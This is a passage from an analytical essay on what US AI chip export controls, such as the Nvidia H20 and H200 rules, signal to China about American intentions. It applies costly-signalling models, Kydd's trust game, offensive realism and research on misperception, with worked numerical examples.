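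If governments can signal only by sinking costs, committed ones have to spend more than an uncommitted one would spend to copy them. An uncommitted government that copied the signal would have a 90% chance of keeping an island worth 4, so it would spend up to 3.6. Committed governments therefore spend just over 3.6, and uncommitted ones spend nothing and lose the island.

Now suppose governments can instead promise their voters that they will fight, and that breaking the promise leaves a government 3 worse off. An uncommitted government that has promised will fight if challenged, because fighting leaves it only 2 worse off. Both kinds of government make the promise, and most rivals stay away.

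| | Sinking costs | Tying hands |
|---|---|---|
| Average result for a committed government | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Average result for an uncommitted government | 0 | 3.4 |
| Average over both | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Chance of war | 5% | 10% |

The example reproduces Fearon's two main results. The first is that leaders never bluff in equilibrium, meaning that no leader incurs a cost, or creates one for backing down, and then fails to respond when challenged. A large enough sunk cost isn't worth incurring for a bluff, and a large enough penalty for breaking a promise makes the leader willing to fight.

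The second result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so raises the risk of war. They lose nothing if a promise deters the rival, but they lose a sunk cost even when it works. In the example, the extra wars come from uncommitted governments that would otherwise have given way.

Real leaders do sometimes bluff, and Fearon left open why his reasoning doesn't always hold. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops both costs money whatever happens and improves the chance of winning a war. When he put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible.

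Export controls are mostly a sunk-cost signal. American companies lose sales soon after a rule takes effect, but the rule does little to stop a president from relaxing it later. The Trump administration granted licences for Nvidia's H20 chip about four months after it began requiring them. In one respect, the controls also resemble military mobilisation as Slantchev describes it, because Washington imposes them more for their direct effect on Chinese power than to send a message.

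### What the lost sales show

A sunk cost shows how much the sender cares, but not why. In the island game, a rival that sees a large payment learns that the government values the island highly, but can't tell whether the government wants it as a defensive outpost or as a base for attacking someone else.

Lost revenue could distinguish a fearful state from a greedy one only if one would give up more than the other to deny chips. Suppose denial is worth $50 billion a year to a fearful America and $30 billion to a greedy one. If denial costs $10 billion, both would deny, and Beijing learns nothing about which one it faces. If it costs $40 billion, only the fearful one would deny, so the sacrifice is evidence of fear. If the two values were swapped, the same $40 billion sacrifice would be evidence of greed.

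A frightened state could be willing to give up more chip revenue than a greedy one, or less. A state that fears for its survival might accept almost any loss, and a state that is greedy for wealth has good reason to keep its sales. But a state that wants to dominate its rival might also accept a heavy loss. People who cite the lost revenue as proof of hostility need to show that a greedy state would accept a loss that a frightened one would not, and the size of the loss doesn't show this.

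Nvidia's loss was substantial at first. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, before the new licence requirement, and then could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. For the next quarter, it forecast revenue of $45 billion after losing about $8 billion in H20 sales, so the requirement cut its expected revenue by roughly 15%.

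Nvidia's other business soon outgrew the loss. In August 2026 the company forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter without assuming any sales of data-centre computing products to China. It then reported $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. A loss of $8 billion would be about 7% of that, although Chinese demand would presumably have grown as well. Nvidia forecasts $130 billion for the quarter after that, again with no such sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If either type of government could bear a cost of this size, bearing it reveals little about which type a government is.

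Beijing is also responsible for some of the missing revenue. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its annual report for the year to January 2026, reports about $60 million in revenue from the H20 licences granted in August 2025, out of a total of $215.9 billion. Washington granted a licence for small amounts of the more powerful H200 in February 2026, but when Nvidia filed the report, it had earned nothing from that licence and didn't know whether China would allow the imports. Its later forecasts of no Chinese sales therefore can't be used to measure American denial.

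Nvidia, which lost the sales, didn't choose the policy. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, had long criticised the controls. Nvidia's loss is evidence of the government's motives only to the extent that the government felt it too, through lower tax receipts or angry companies. Under the H200 arrangement, the chips have to pass through the United States for inspection and incur a 25% tariff on the way, so blocking those sales costs the government money more directly. Even then, Beijing would need to know whether a frightened government or a greedy one would be more willing to give up that money.

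### Where fear explains less

Fear may lead nearly every security-seeking state to withhold the fastest chips, but it doesn't explain every other control equally well. The cap on H200 shipments, for example, is tied to the exporter's American sales, which protects America's lead. A government worried about weapons laboratories would care how many chips reach them, and that has little to do with how many chips Americans buy. The requirement that buyers screen their own customers fits that worry better.

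The remote-access rule of November 2026 is also hard to attribute to fear of particular weapons. Morrison Foerster describes it as part of a larger effort to limit the computing that Chinese companies need to build and use frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes. BIS presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips abroad. Beijing can therefore explain the rule by whatever motive it already saw behind those restrictions, and it has little reason to change its mind about whether that motive was fear.

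A benign China might also refuse to believe that anyone fears it, as Kydd's model predicts. It would then set f low even if American officials were sincerely frightened. Glaser notes that a spiral between pure security seekers requires only that a state's rival think the state might already feel secure. Suspicion can therefore grow, if only slightly, whenever f is below 1.

Defenders of the controls can answer that even a benign China should expect some fear. Glaser points out that a state can never be sure its rival won't become greedier, because today's leaders can't bind their successors. An American government could trust the present Chinese leadership and still refuse to help build a computing industry that a later one would inherit. Even a China that knows it is harmless should therefore assign a higher value to f. But nothing the present Chinese leadership does could fully remove a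 fear of its successors, so Beijing might conclude that the United States was not greedy and still see little to gain from restraint.

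## The case that intentions cannot be read from signals, and the models that answer it

The two arguments so far disagree about how frightened a security-seeking America is likely to be, but both assume that Beijing could learn something from American conduct if it judged that fear correctly. Offensive realists doubt that Beijing could learn much from any conduct. They belong to the branch of structural realism which holds that great powers seek as much power as they can because they can't be sure what their rivals intend. If they are right, refusing to sell chips does little to increase China's suspicion, and selling them would do little to reduce it.

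### Hidden and changeable intentions

John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, argues in *The Gathering Storm* (2010) that a state can count a rival's weapons but can't verify its intentions, which exist only in the minds of its leaders. Leaders sometimes lie to foreigners about their intentions, and experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union meant to dominate Eurasia. Even if Chinese analysts could establish what the sitting president wants, they could not know who will run American foreign policy in five or ten years.

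In the 2015 International Security policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Rosato considers other evidence that states might use to judge intentions. Great powers rarely cut their arms by much, because this could leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute. Defensive weapons are a poor guide because governments can't agree on which weapons are defensive, as delegates to the World Disarmament Conference discovered in 1932. Members of the League of Nations and the United Nations did not have to renounce force explicitly, so joining proved little. Past conduct is informative only if the same leaders still have the same goals and face the same circumstances. Peaceful states also have reasons to mislead, since looking aggressive may deter an attacker.

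Rosato also separates a state's goals from its plans. A state that wants only security may plan to get it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals. So a Chinese leader who was certain that the United States wanted only security still wouldn't know whether it planned to live with a strong China or to cripple it. A security seeker, as Kydd defines it, does not want to exploit a cooperative rival, but it might still try to cripple China out of fear, and China would suffer just as much as if the motive were exploitation.

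Mearsheimer doesn't expect AI to change this. In a 2024 Global Times interview, *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*, he said that the tragedy of great-power politics comes from the lack of a higher authority, and that AI doesn't provide one. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), quoted in India's World, he writes that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

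### How much uncertainty the argument needs

Offensive realists make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a state's conduct carries almost no information about its intentions, so the likelihood ratio for nearly any action is close to 1. The second is that a state should prepare for the worst whatever it believes. If only the second were true, the chip controls could convince Beijing that America is greedy without changing Chinese policy, because Beijing was already preparing for a greedy America.

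The first claim is in tension with Mearsheimer's description of how the United States looks from China. He writes that anyone in China who judged American intentions by American forces would probably conclude that the United States wants to overturn the status quo. He adds that anyone who judged by its recent behaviour would almost certainly think it dangerous, since as of 2010 it had been at war for 14 of the previous 21 years. Mearsheimer considers past behaviour a bad guide and is glad that states usually ignore it. But if Chinese analysts draw such conclusions from aircraft carriers, they can also draw them from export controls, whether or not they should.

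The point about future leaders is sound but proves less than offensive realists want. Suppose Beijing starts at even odds that the American government is greedy or security-seeking, then becomes 90% sure that the present one is security-seeking. Suppose it also sees a 30% chance that the next president's aims will be unrelated to this one's, which would put it back at even odds. Its estimate that the next government will be greedy is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 22%, which is higher than the 10% for the present government but still well below 50%. Changes of government make what a state has learned about its rival less informative, but they make it useless only if each new government's aims are unrelated to the last one's.

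A related dispute is over whether many weak clues can add up to a strong one. Rosato rejects this idea in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book on intentions. Suppose the United States performs ten friendly acts, each only 0.8 times as likely from a greedy state as from a security-seeking one. If each act is independent evidence, the probability that the United States is greedy falls from 50% to about 10%. But if any greedy government willing to fake the first act would also fake the other nine, only the first act counts, and the probability falls only to about 44%. Ten speeches about limited aims are like the second case, since a deceiver who can give one can give ten. Ten large shipments of chips are closer to the first, because each shipment would further shrink a greedy America's lead.

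The claim that states must prepare for the worst depends on how bad the worst is. In the earlier example from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's security dilemma, a security seeker lost 1 if it was exploited, and cooperating was worthwhile at a suspicion of up to one third. If the loss is 10, the cutoff falls to about 5%, and if it is 100, to 0.5%. The cutoff reaches zero only if the loss is infinite. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, makes a similar objection in words, arguing that the theory rests on the unstated assumption that national survival is an absolute goal. A state might reasonably treat an invasion as a threat to that goal, but it could treat a chip sale the same way only if it thought the sale could decide whether it survives.

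### Kydd's two-round trust game

*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) replied to Rosato directly, but Kydd had already built the most influential model of how states can learn to trust each other. He presented it in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in his 2005 book. In the model, two suspicious states can begin with a small cooperative step. If the step is the right size, a state that wants to cooperate will risk it, while a state that wants to exploit its rival will not bother to pretend.

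Each of the game's two players is either benign, with the preferences of a security seeker, or hostile, with those of a greedy state. Each knows its own type and believes that the other is benign with probability t, which Kydd calls trust. In the first round, both simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust, and chooses again in a second round. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second.

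Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the game these second-round payoffs, which they later paid to experimental subjects in dollars:

| Outcome | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The results below are calculated from these published payoffs. In a single round, a hostile player always does better by defecting. A benign player who cooperates gets 1 if the other player is benign and also cooperates, and 0 otherwise, for an average of t. A benign player who defects gets 2/3 if the other player cooperates and 1/3 if not, for an average of (1 + t)/3. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when t is 1/2 or more. If two benign players each think there is a 40% chance that the other is benign,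 both will defect, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation.

A second round can make signals informative. Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, so everyone's type is known by the second. For this to hold, each type must prefer its own first-round move to the other type's.

- A benign player who cooperates expects αt now and t + (1 − t)/3 later. If it defects, it expects α(1 + t)/3 now and only 1/3 later, because the other player will take it for hostile. For t below 1/2, it prefers to cooperate if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t).
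- A hostile player who defects expects α(1 + 2t)/3 now and 1/3 later. If it pretends to be benign, it expects 2αt/3 now and (1 + 2t)/3 later, when it can exploit a benign player it has fooled. It prefers to defect at once if α is at least 2t.

So the types separate when α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). If the first step is below this range, hostile players at least sometimes find it worthwhile to pretend to be benign. If it is above the range, even benign players are too afraid to take it.

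| Trust (t) | Smallest α that separates the types | Largest α that separates the types |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The upper limit is always above the lower one because both types lose the same amount when the other player exploits them, but only the hostile type gives up something by not exploiting. In his 2005 book, Kydd concluded that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". If he is right, rational states can learn one another's aims. Yoder and Haynes discuss a later model by Acharya and Ramsay that supports offensive realism, but its players can only talk, and they give up nothing by doing so.

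The table also shows how precisely the first step must be sized. At a trust of 0.1, it has to be worth between 20% and 25% of the second. A step worth 30% would separate the types only if trust were between about 0.12 and 0.15. Governments don't know each other's trust to the nearest few percentage points, and they don't agree on what a concession is worth. Kydd's guarantee also requires that the first step can shrink as trust falls. If α were fixed at 1, the types could not separate at any trust below 1/4.

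The game can be applied to the earlier dispute over chips if selling the chips counts as cooperation in the first round, the second round is some larger question, such as military restraint in Asia, and t is American trust in China. If t is 1/3, a security-seeking United States would sell unless the chips mattered more than twice as much as the larger question. Within the window, a refusal would show that the United States was greedy. If t is 0.1, a security-seeking United States would refuse once the chips mattered more than a quarter as much as the larger question, so both types would refuse and Beijing would learn nothing. The share f of security-seeking Americas that deny the chips is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

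Defenders who compare chips to nuclear submarines, or AI to the Industrial Revolution, imply that α is large, while critics who point to medical research and online shopping imply that it is small. Offensive realists may well be right about the part of the game where stakes are high and trust is low, but they wrongly treat it as the whole game. Even there, two states that can't risk trusting each other over chips might be able to start with something less valuable.

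### The game in the laboratory

Real officials may not reason like Kydd's players, so Yoder and Haynes had people play the game for money at Purdue University. They recruited 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, the computer paired two players at random and showed each one their own type and the chance that the other was benign (one third, one half or two thirds). The stakes of the first round, α, also varied, taking values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Between rounds, players guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents if right, and stated their confidence in the guess.

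Signalling worked in the direction Kydd predicted, with cooperation becoming better evidence of benign intent as the stakes rose. Benign players made under 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If about half of all players were benign, a benign player was at most one and a half times as likely as a hostile one to make such a move at the lowest stakes, and between five and six times as likely at the highest. Players' trust also rose more after a riskier cooperative move. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

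They cooperated much less than the model predicts, however, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. In theory, benign pairs should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Across all levels of trust, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40%. With high trust, it peaked at 54%. With low trust and intermediate stakes, benign pairs still ended in conflict 60 to 80% of the time, although the model predicts that at least some of those stakes would let them identify each other.

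Many players were too pessimistic and lost money by it. At high trust and an α of 0.6, cooperating in the first round earned 91 cents on average and defecting earned 65. Yoder and Haynes looked at benign players for whom cooperating first was the rational choice. When the other player cooperated, those who had defected raised their trust by 0.19 on average, and those who had cooperated raised it by 0.25. The defectors then guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for the cooperators. More practice did not noticeably change how people played. The pessimists behaved much as offensive realists say states do, but they were only part of the population. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how some leaders behave.

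Benign players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time in cases where a rational benign player would have cooperated. Even if every hostile player had defected, a defection would have been only about 2.3 times as likely from a hostile player as from a benign one. If Beijing initially saw a 30% chance that the United States was greedy, a refusal to sell chips would, at that ratio, raise its estimate to about 50%. If American officials are as timid as these students, a refusal is moderate evidence of greed even where it would be proof in the model. A Chinese analyst who assumed that security-seeking governments always act rationally would then read too much into it.

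Yoder and Haynes ran their experiment on students, who may not behave as officials would. They cite earlier research in which undergraduates and military officers differed in their choices and in how they handled uncertainty. They argue that if students reason less well than policymakers, the experiment was a hard test for Kydd's model, which makes its support for the direction of his effects more convincing. They accept that the same reasoning weakens their other result, because more rational policymakers might cooperate more often than the students did. However, their subjects included many economics majors, who may understand strategic games better than most people.

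Apart from its use of students, the experiment also made reassurance easier than it is in diplomacy. Players knew the exact stakes and the exact probability that the other player was benign, and they could lose at most a couple of dollars. The lowest level of trust they faced was one third. The experiment therefore doesn't test Kydd's boldest claim, which is about states that trust each other far less than that, where the window is narrow. In early trials that used only low trust, reassurance was so rare that Yoder and Haynes added higher levels to see the full pattern. They point out that lower success at low trust doesn't refute Kydd, since the window in his own model shrinks as trust falls. It does make his guarantee less useful to two governments that begin deeply suspicious of each other.

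### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Few scholars doubt that a state can convince a rival it is willing to fight, but it is far more controversial whether a state can convince a rival it is harmless. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why the two tasks differ. In coercive bargaining, states know they disagree and each tries to look more determined than it may be, whereas in reassurance a state tries to look more compatible with its rival than it may be. Yoder identifies three obstacles that affect reassurance more than coercive bargaining. Unlike Rosato, he does not think they make reassurance impossible.

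The first obstacle to reading intentions is a shift in power. Whatever its intentions, a rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, because the stronger state could still stop its rise. Yoder gives the example of China, which cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s. A greedy China would have done the same to avoid containment, so American observers could not tell from its cooperation whether China was greedy. A rising state's threats to fight are more believable, because its willingness to fight will only grow with its power.

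This obstacle makes it more believable that a state denying chips is acting out of fear. If decades of Chinese cooperation could not settle the question of China's aims, a security-seeking United States could easily have remained afraid, and Beijing should raise its estimate of f. How much Beijing wants to know about American aims depends on how it expects power to shift. Yoder argues that a declining state's aims matter less to a rising state, which will become less vulnerable to it and has already seen how it behaved at the height of its power. If Beijing expects American decline, it may therefore care less about what the controls reveal than about how long they delay China's rise. If AI reversed the shift in power and put the United States further ahead, American restraint today would become a poorer guide to American conduct later.

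Denial may also help Washington to learn about China. Yoder describes a strategy of limited containment that continues whatever the rising state does. If a hostile state will meet some opposition anyway, it gains less by pretending to be friendly, so its rival can take friendly behaviour more seriously. On this reasoning, chip controls that stayed in place whatever China conceded would make Chinese concessions on other matters more credible. But the controls would hurt a benign China as much as a hostile one, and their permanence might alarm it and make it trust America less.

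Yoder's second obstacle is that most reassuring acts hurt honest states too. In Fearon's account of tying hands, a state that intends to fight loses nothing by promising its voters that it will, but a state that intends to live in peace still exposes itself if it cuts its forces, because a third country might attack. Promises don't solve the problem, since voters who distrust the rival are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to treat it well. In experiments that Yoder cites, audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or did not arise.

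Suppose we change the trust game so that cooperating in the first round lowers either type's payoff by an extra amount c, however little is at stake. A president who licensed even a modest sale of chips might suffer such a loss for looking soft on China. With the other payoffs as before, the window now runs from 2t − 3c to (2t − 3c)/(1 − 2t). If c is 0.07 and trust is 1/3, the types still separate for α between about 0.46 and 1.37. If trust is 0.1, no window remains, and a benign player won't take even the smallest first step. Kydd's guarantee that some first step will always work fails if every step carries a fixed loss and trust is low enough.

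Beijing should then expect many security-seeking American governments to keep refusing, even when a sale would do them little military harm, so it would learn less from each refusal. It would learn more from a sale if a greedy government would be less willing than a security-seeking one to accept the political damage, but a greedy government might accept it for the revenue.

The remaining obstacle is that a state may not know which issue drives a rival's action. China may want control of the South China Sea for its natural resources, for regional military power, for command of trade routes, or because the islands matter to its national identity. Yoder notes that the United States would find some of these motives much more threatening than others, so a China with threatening motives has reason to claim the harmless ones. Likewise, the United States would have reason to present the chip controls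 as a policy against weapons even if it wanted to hold back the Chinese economy.

Relaxing the controls is just as ambiguous. When the Trump administration reversed course on chip sales in 2025, some China hawks assumed that such a conciliatory move was meant to win concessions in trade talks, according to Phenomenal World (2025). The article itself saw signs that the administration was changing its theory of how to compete with China. If the sales were a bargaining move, Beijing could learn from them only what Washington wanted at the time. A change in strategy would reveal more about American aims, but a government that hoped to keep China dependent on American chips would also have allowed the sales.

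Using the controls as leverage also makes intentions harder to read, because it changes what an honest government wants to convey. A security-seeking United States that hoped to trade chips for something else would gain by seeming reluctant to part with them. Yoder sees a similar change in China, which used to play down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea and now advertises its willingness to fight for them, in the hope of winning concessions. A bargaining state may look greedier than it is, so a refusal during trade talks is weaker evidence of greed than the same refusal when nothing is being negotiated.

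## The case that rivals read denial through bias and prior belief

Rosato and Yoder disagree about how much a state can learn from its rival's conduct. Unlike either of them, scholars who draw on psychology often blame the difficulty of learning on poor reasoning. These scholars think Beijing's conclusions from the chip controls depend less on the controls than on what Chinese leaders already believed about the United States and on mental habits that most leaders share.

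### Fitting the evidence to the image

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) argues that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories and images they already hold, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and when they are confident in the theory. Jervis cites an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards in the wrong colours, such as red spades. People took longer to recognise these than normal cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones at first. Once they had correctly identified one, they spotted others much faster.

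Export rules are very ambiguous evidence of intent. The January 2026 rule opened a path for H200 sales to China but kept a presumption of denial for anything stronger. A Chinese official who already thought Washington wanted to hold China down would notice the presumption of denial and the cap on shipments, while one who thought Washington was worried about weapons would notice the customer screening. Both could become more confident in their original view.

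Neither official is necessarily reasoning badly. Jervis points out that people need theories to interpret facts, and that it would be unwise to revise a well-supported theory whenever a fact doesn't fit it. He adds that Winston Churchill did not weigh each Nazi action with an open mind. Churchill fitted ambiguous facts to his own view, much as Neville Chamberlain did, but his view was correct. So we can't judge how well someone reasoned, or whether they were biased, only by whether they were right. Still, Jervis thinks leaders err more often by clinging to a view than by giving it up too easily.

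One error he describes, which amounts to misjudging a likelihood ratio, is forgetting that evidence consistent with one theory may be just as consistent with another. Before Germany invaded Norway in 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards the Norwegian coast. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took the course as confirmation. But an invasion fleet would have started out on the same course, so seeing it shouldn't have made them more confident. A refusal to sell chips is similarly weak evidence of motive if a frightened America and a greedy one would both refuse.

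### Seeing a plan in a divided government

Jervis also argues that governments see one another as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. A government knows about its own internal quarrels but sees only the policies that result from another's. It then finds a rational explanation for those policies, even though it knows that such an explanation could not account for its own policies.

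American chip policy is easy to misread in this way. In 2025 the government restricted the H20, changed course within months and arranged to take a share of the revenue. Suppose one department proposes a restriction, the White House softens it after a company objects, and officials tighten it again when members of Congress complain. An American who sat through the meetings would remember confusion, but a Chinese analyst who saw only the sequence might conclude that Washington had planned all along to create leverage and then sell it.

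A rival that overestimates how coordinated American policy is will read too much into each rule. In the first of the earlier examples, a greedy America always refused to sell and a security-seeking one refused 20% of the time, so a refusal raised Beijing's estimate of greed from 25% to about 63%. Now suppose that half of American decisions result from internal bargaining, which produces a refusal half the time whatever the country's aims. A greedy America then refuses 75% of the time and a security-seeking one 35%. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 2.1, and a refusal raises the estimate only to about 42%.

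Misreading a divided government can also make a rival look friendlier than it is. Jervis notes that in 1918 Allied governments wrongly thought Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly to the Japanese foreign minister, who held the minority view. Chinese officials who heard mainly from chip companies and trade negotiators could underestimate how many people in Washington oppose chip sales to China.

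Muddled policymaking may explain the date of a rule or the level of a threshold, but it is a poor explanation for a refusal that has outlasted a change of party in the White House.

### Assuming that one's own aims are obvious

Governments that aren't hiding their intentions tend to assume that others perceive them accurately, and officials who have worked on a plan for a long time expect its message to be clear. Jervis cites George Quester's study of bombing in the Second World War. For the first eighteen months, Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, wanted to limit the targets. Each knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly thought the other side knew them too.

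American officials who exempted consumer chips in 2023 may likewise think it obvious that they meant to spare ordinary trade. They may also have read intelligence that Beijing doesn't know about. Unshared information can cause misunderstanding even between officers of the same government who are trying to help each other. In November 1941 Washington warned General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside, but Short thought it meant sabotage. Washington wrongly believed he had seen intercepted Japanese messages that pointed to a surprise attack.

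The same habit could distort China's estimate of American fear. Chinese leaders who know they plan no attack may find it hard to believe that anyone expects one, and so underestimate f, the share of security-seeking American governments that are fearful. A benign state in Kydd's model also sets f low, but its estimate is correct. In Jervis's account, the low estimate is a failure of imagination. If most security-seeking American governments would be afraid of a harmless China and Beijing still put the share at one in ten, Kydd's explanation would not account for the error.

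Some officials can see their country as outsiders do. Jervis quotes Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, replying to a 1907 memorandum on the German threat. Unlike most of his countrymen, Sanderson thought that a foreigner reading the British press must see the Empire as "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", which screamed whenever anyone came near.

### Character and circumstance

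Jonathan Mercer, an American political scientist, proposed a more specific bias in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argued that observers attribute a state's unwelcome acts to its character and its welcome acts to circumstances. Only explanations based on character help much in predicting what the state will do next, so unwelcome acts build a reputation and welcome ones don't. Mercer studied reputations for resolve in crises before the First World War, but the argument also applies to chip controls. Beijing would treat a new restriction as evidence of America's character, but would attribute a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to the company's lobbying.

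So tightening should raise Beijing's suspicion more than loosening lowers it. Suppose that each year a greedy America tightens the controls with probability two thirds and otherwise loosens them, and that a security-seeking America does the reverse. Each tightening then doubles the odds that America is greedy, and each loosening halves them. If Beijing starts out 30% sure that America is greedy and sees three tightenings and three loosenings, Bayes' rule leaves it at 30%. If it counts the tightenings but ignores the loosenings, it ends at 77%.

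Jervis had suggested something similar. He wrote that states overestimate their influence when others do what they want, and blame the other side's internal forces when others don't. After the Russian Revolution, for example, American representatives protested to the Bolsheviks about several of their actions and took the credit when the Bolsheviks changed position. If Beijing thought this way, it would conclude from a relaxation of export controls that pressure on Washington works, and would learn nothing about American aims.

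Mercer thinks the observer's desires drive the bias, whereas Jervis thinks expectations usually matter more than desires when the two clash. This difference matters little for a suspicious Chinese official, who both expects American hostility and dislikes it. It matters more for an official who trusted the United States in October 2022. Jervis's theory suggests that this official would try to explain the controls away, while Mercer's suggests that he would blame them on American character.

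The size of the October 2022 package may have made it harder to explain away. According to The Cove's *Book Review* of a new edition of Jervis's 1976 book, people don't usually examine their basic beliefs until shocks and unpleasant choices force them to. In the 1968 article, Jervis adds that people can more easily fit contradictory information into an old image when it arrives bit by bit. If so, one large package of controls would alarm a trusting China more than a series of small ones would. A series of small concessions would also be the least effective way to reassure a suspicious China.

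### What leaders and analysts notice

Officials in Beijing may not all look at the same evidence. Yarhi-Milo (2013) tested this possibility in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, using 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She examined how the Carter administration judged Soviet intentions as détente collapsed, how the Reagan administration judged them as the Cold War ended, and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions before the Second World War. Her "selective attention" thesis holds that personal biases and organisational habits determine which indicators an observer treats as credible. The documents strongly supported this thesis, but gave only mixed support to the rival theses that observers infer intentions from a state's behaviour or from its military capabilities.

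Leaders relied on vivid information, above all on meetings with their counterparts, and often ignored their own experts, as she explained in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. Intelligence analysts concentrated on factors such as military capability. If Chinese institutions work the same way, a top leader would be least likely to notice evidence such as a threshold for performance density. He might give more weight to an hour with the American president, and his analysts might focus more on American missiles. The controls would then affect Chinese beliefs about American aims less than any of the formulas imply.

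All three cases involve American and British observers judging military rivals, so they are a weak guide to how Chinese leaders interpret an economic restriction. A leader's reliance on meetings isn't obviously foolish, although it would help a rival who is good at lying.

### Experiments on receivers

In theory, a receiver understands a costly signal as the sender intends. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible*, Quek (2016) tested this for sunk costs in three controlled experiments. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as Fearon's theory predicts, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected.

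Later experiments gave the theory more support. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) found that sunk costs and tied hands made a threat more credible when the cost was high, but that a low cost had no more effect than none. If reassurance works similarly, which Quek did not test, Washington would reassure a rival no more by licensing a few weak chips than by giving a speech.

Receivers seem to understand tied hands fairly well. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed 1,404 Americans about an imaginary country that objected to a US military base next door. In some versions its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others the leader made no threat. Respondents were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think the leader's own people would approve after an empty threat than after no threat. Before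 respondents knew the outcome, a threat also raised the share who thought an attack likely, by 21.8 points if the country was a democracy and 23.7 if it was a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. So ordinary people can follow a rival's basic domestic politics, but they may miss institutional differences between regimes.

These three studies are about threats. *Quick on the Draw* compared hostile and friendly acts in a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Its result resembles Mercer's prediction. Respondents accepted mobilising a small part of an army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not accept withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. The study calls this a negativity bias. The respondents were not Chinese officials, though, and bias may not explain the whole gap, because a government can send withdrawn troops back.

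### Hostility without bias

Long hostility between two states that would both prefer peace doesn't prove that either is biased. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show this by distinguishing three problems. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, misperception is imperfect observation of its actions, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what it has perceived or how much it trusts you. By these definitions, most of what Jervis called misperception is mistrust.

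The May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries shows how the three could combine. Suppose Washington means only to clarify an old rule, but Beijing takes it for a new restriction and retaliates. Washington doesn't know how Beijing read the guidance, so the retaliation looks unprovoked and Washington responds in kind. That response then seems to confirm Beijing's original reading, even though each side has drawn a reasonable conclusion from what it could see.

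How such a quarrel ends depends on what the two sides know. In the Acemoglu and Wolitzky model, they eventually return to cooperation if misperceptions are public, meaning both can see when one has occurred. If misperceptions are private, a single one can lead to permanent conflict. Players with limited memories cycle between spirals of conflict and long periods of peace. None of these results depends on psychology, so showing that Beijing is biased requires looking at how its beliefs change.

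### What would show bias

An observer who follows Bayes' rule can start with any belief, but the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability, must equal its current one. If tightening the controls would raise Beijing's suspicion, loosening them must lower it. The less Beijing expects a loosening, the larger that fall must be relative to the rise.

Suppose Beijing sees a 60% chance that America is greedy. It thinks a greedy America would be 90% likely to tighten the controls and a security-seeking one 65% likely, and that either would otherwise loosen them.

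| What Washington does | How likely Beijing thinks it is | Probability of greed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tightens | 80% | 67.5% |
| Loosens | 20% | 30% |

The tightening adds 7.5 points and the loosening removes 30. A suspicious but rational Beijing should therefore react more to loosening, which is the opposite of Mercer's prediction. A trusting Beijing would expect loosening, so even without bias it should react more to tightening, as Mercer predicts. A stronger reaction to tightening is therefore a sign of bias only in an observer who expected the tightening.

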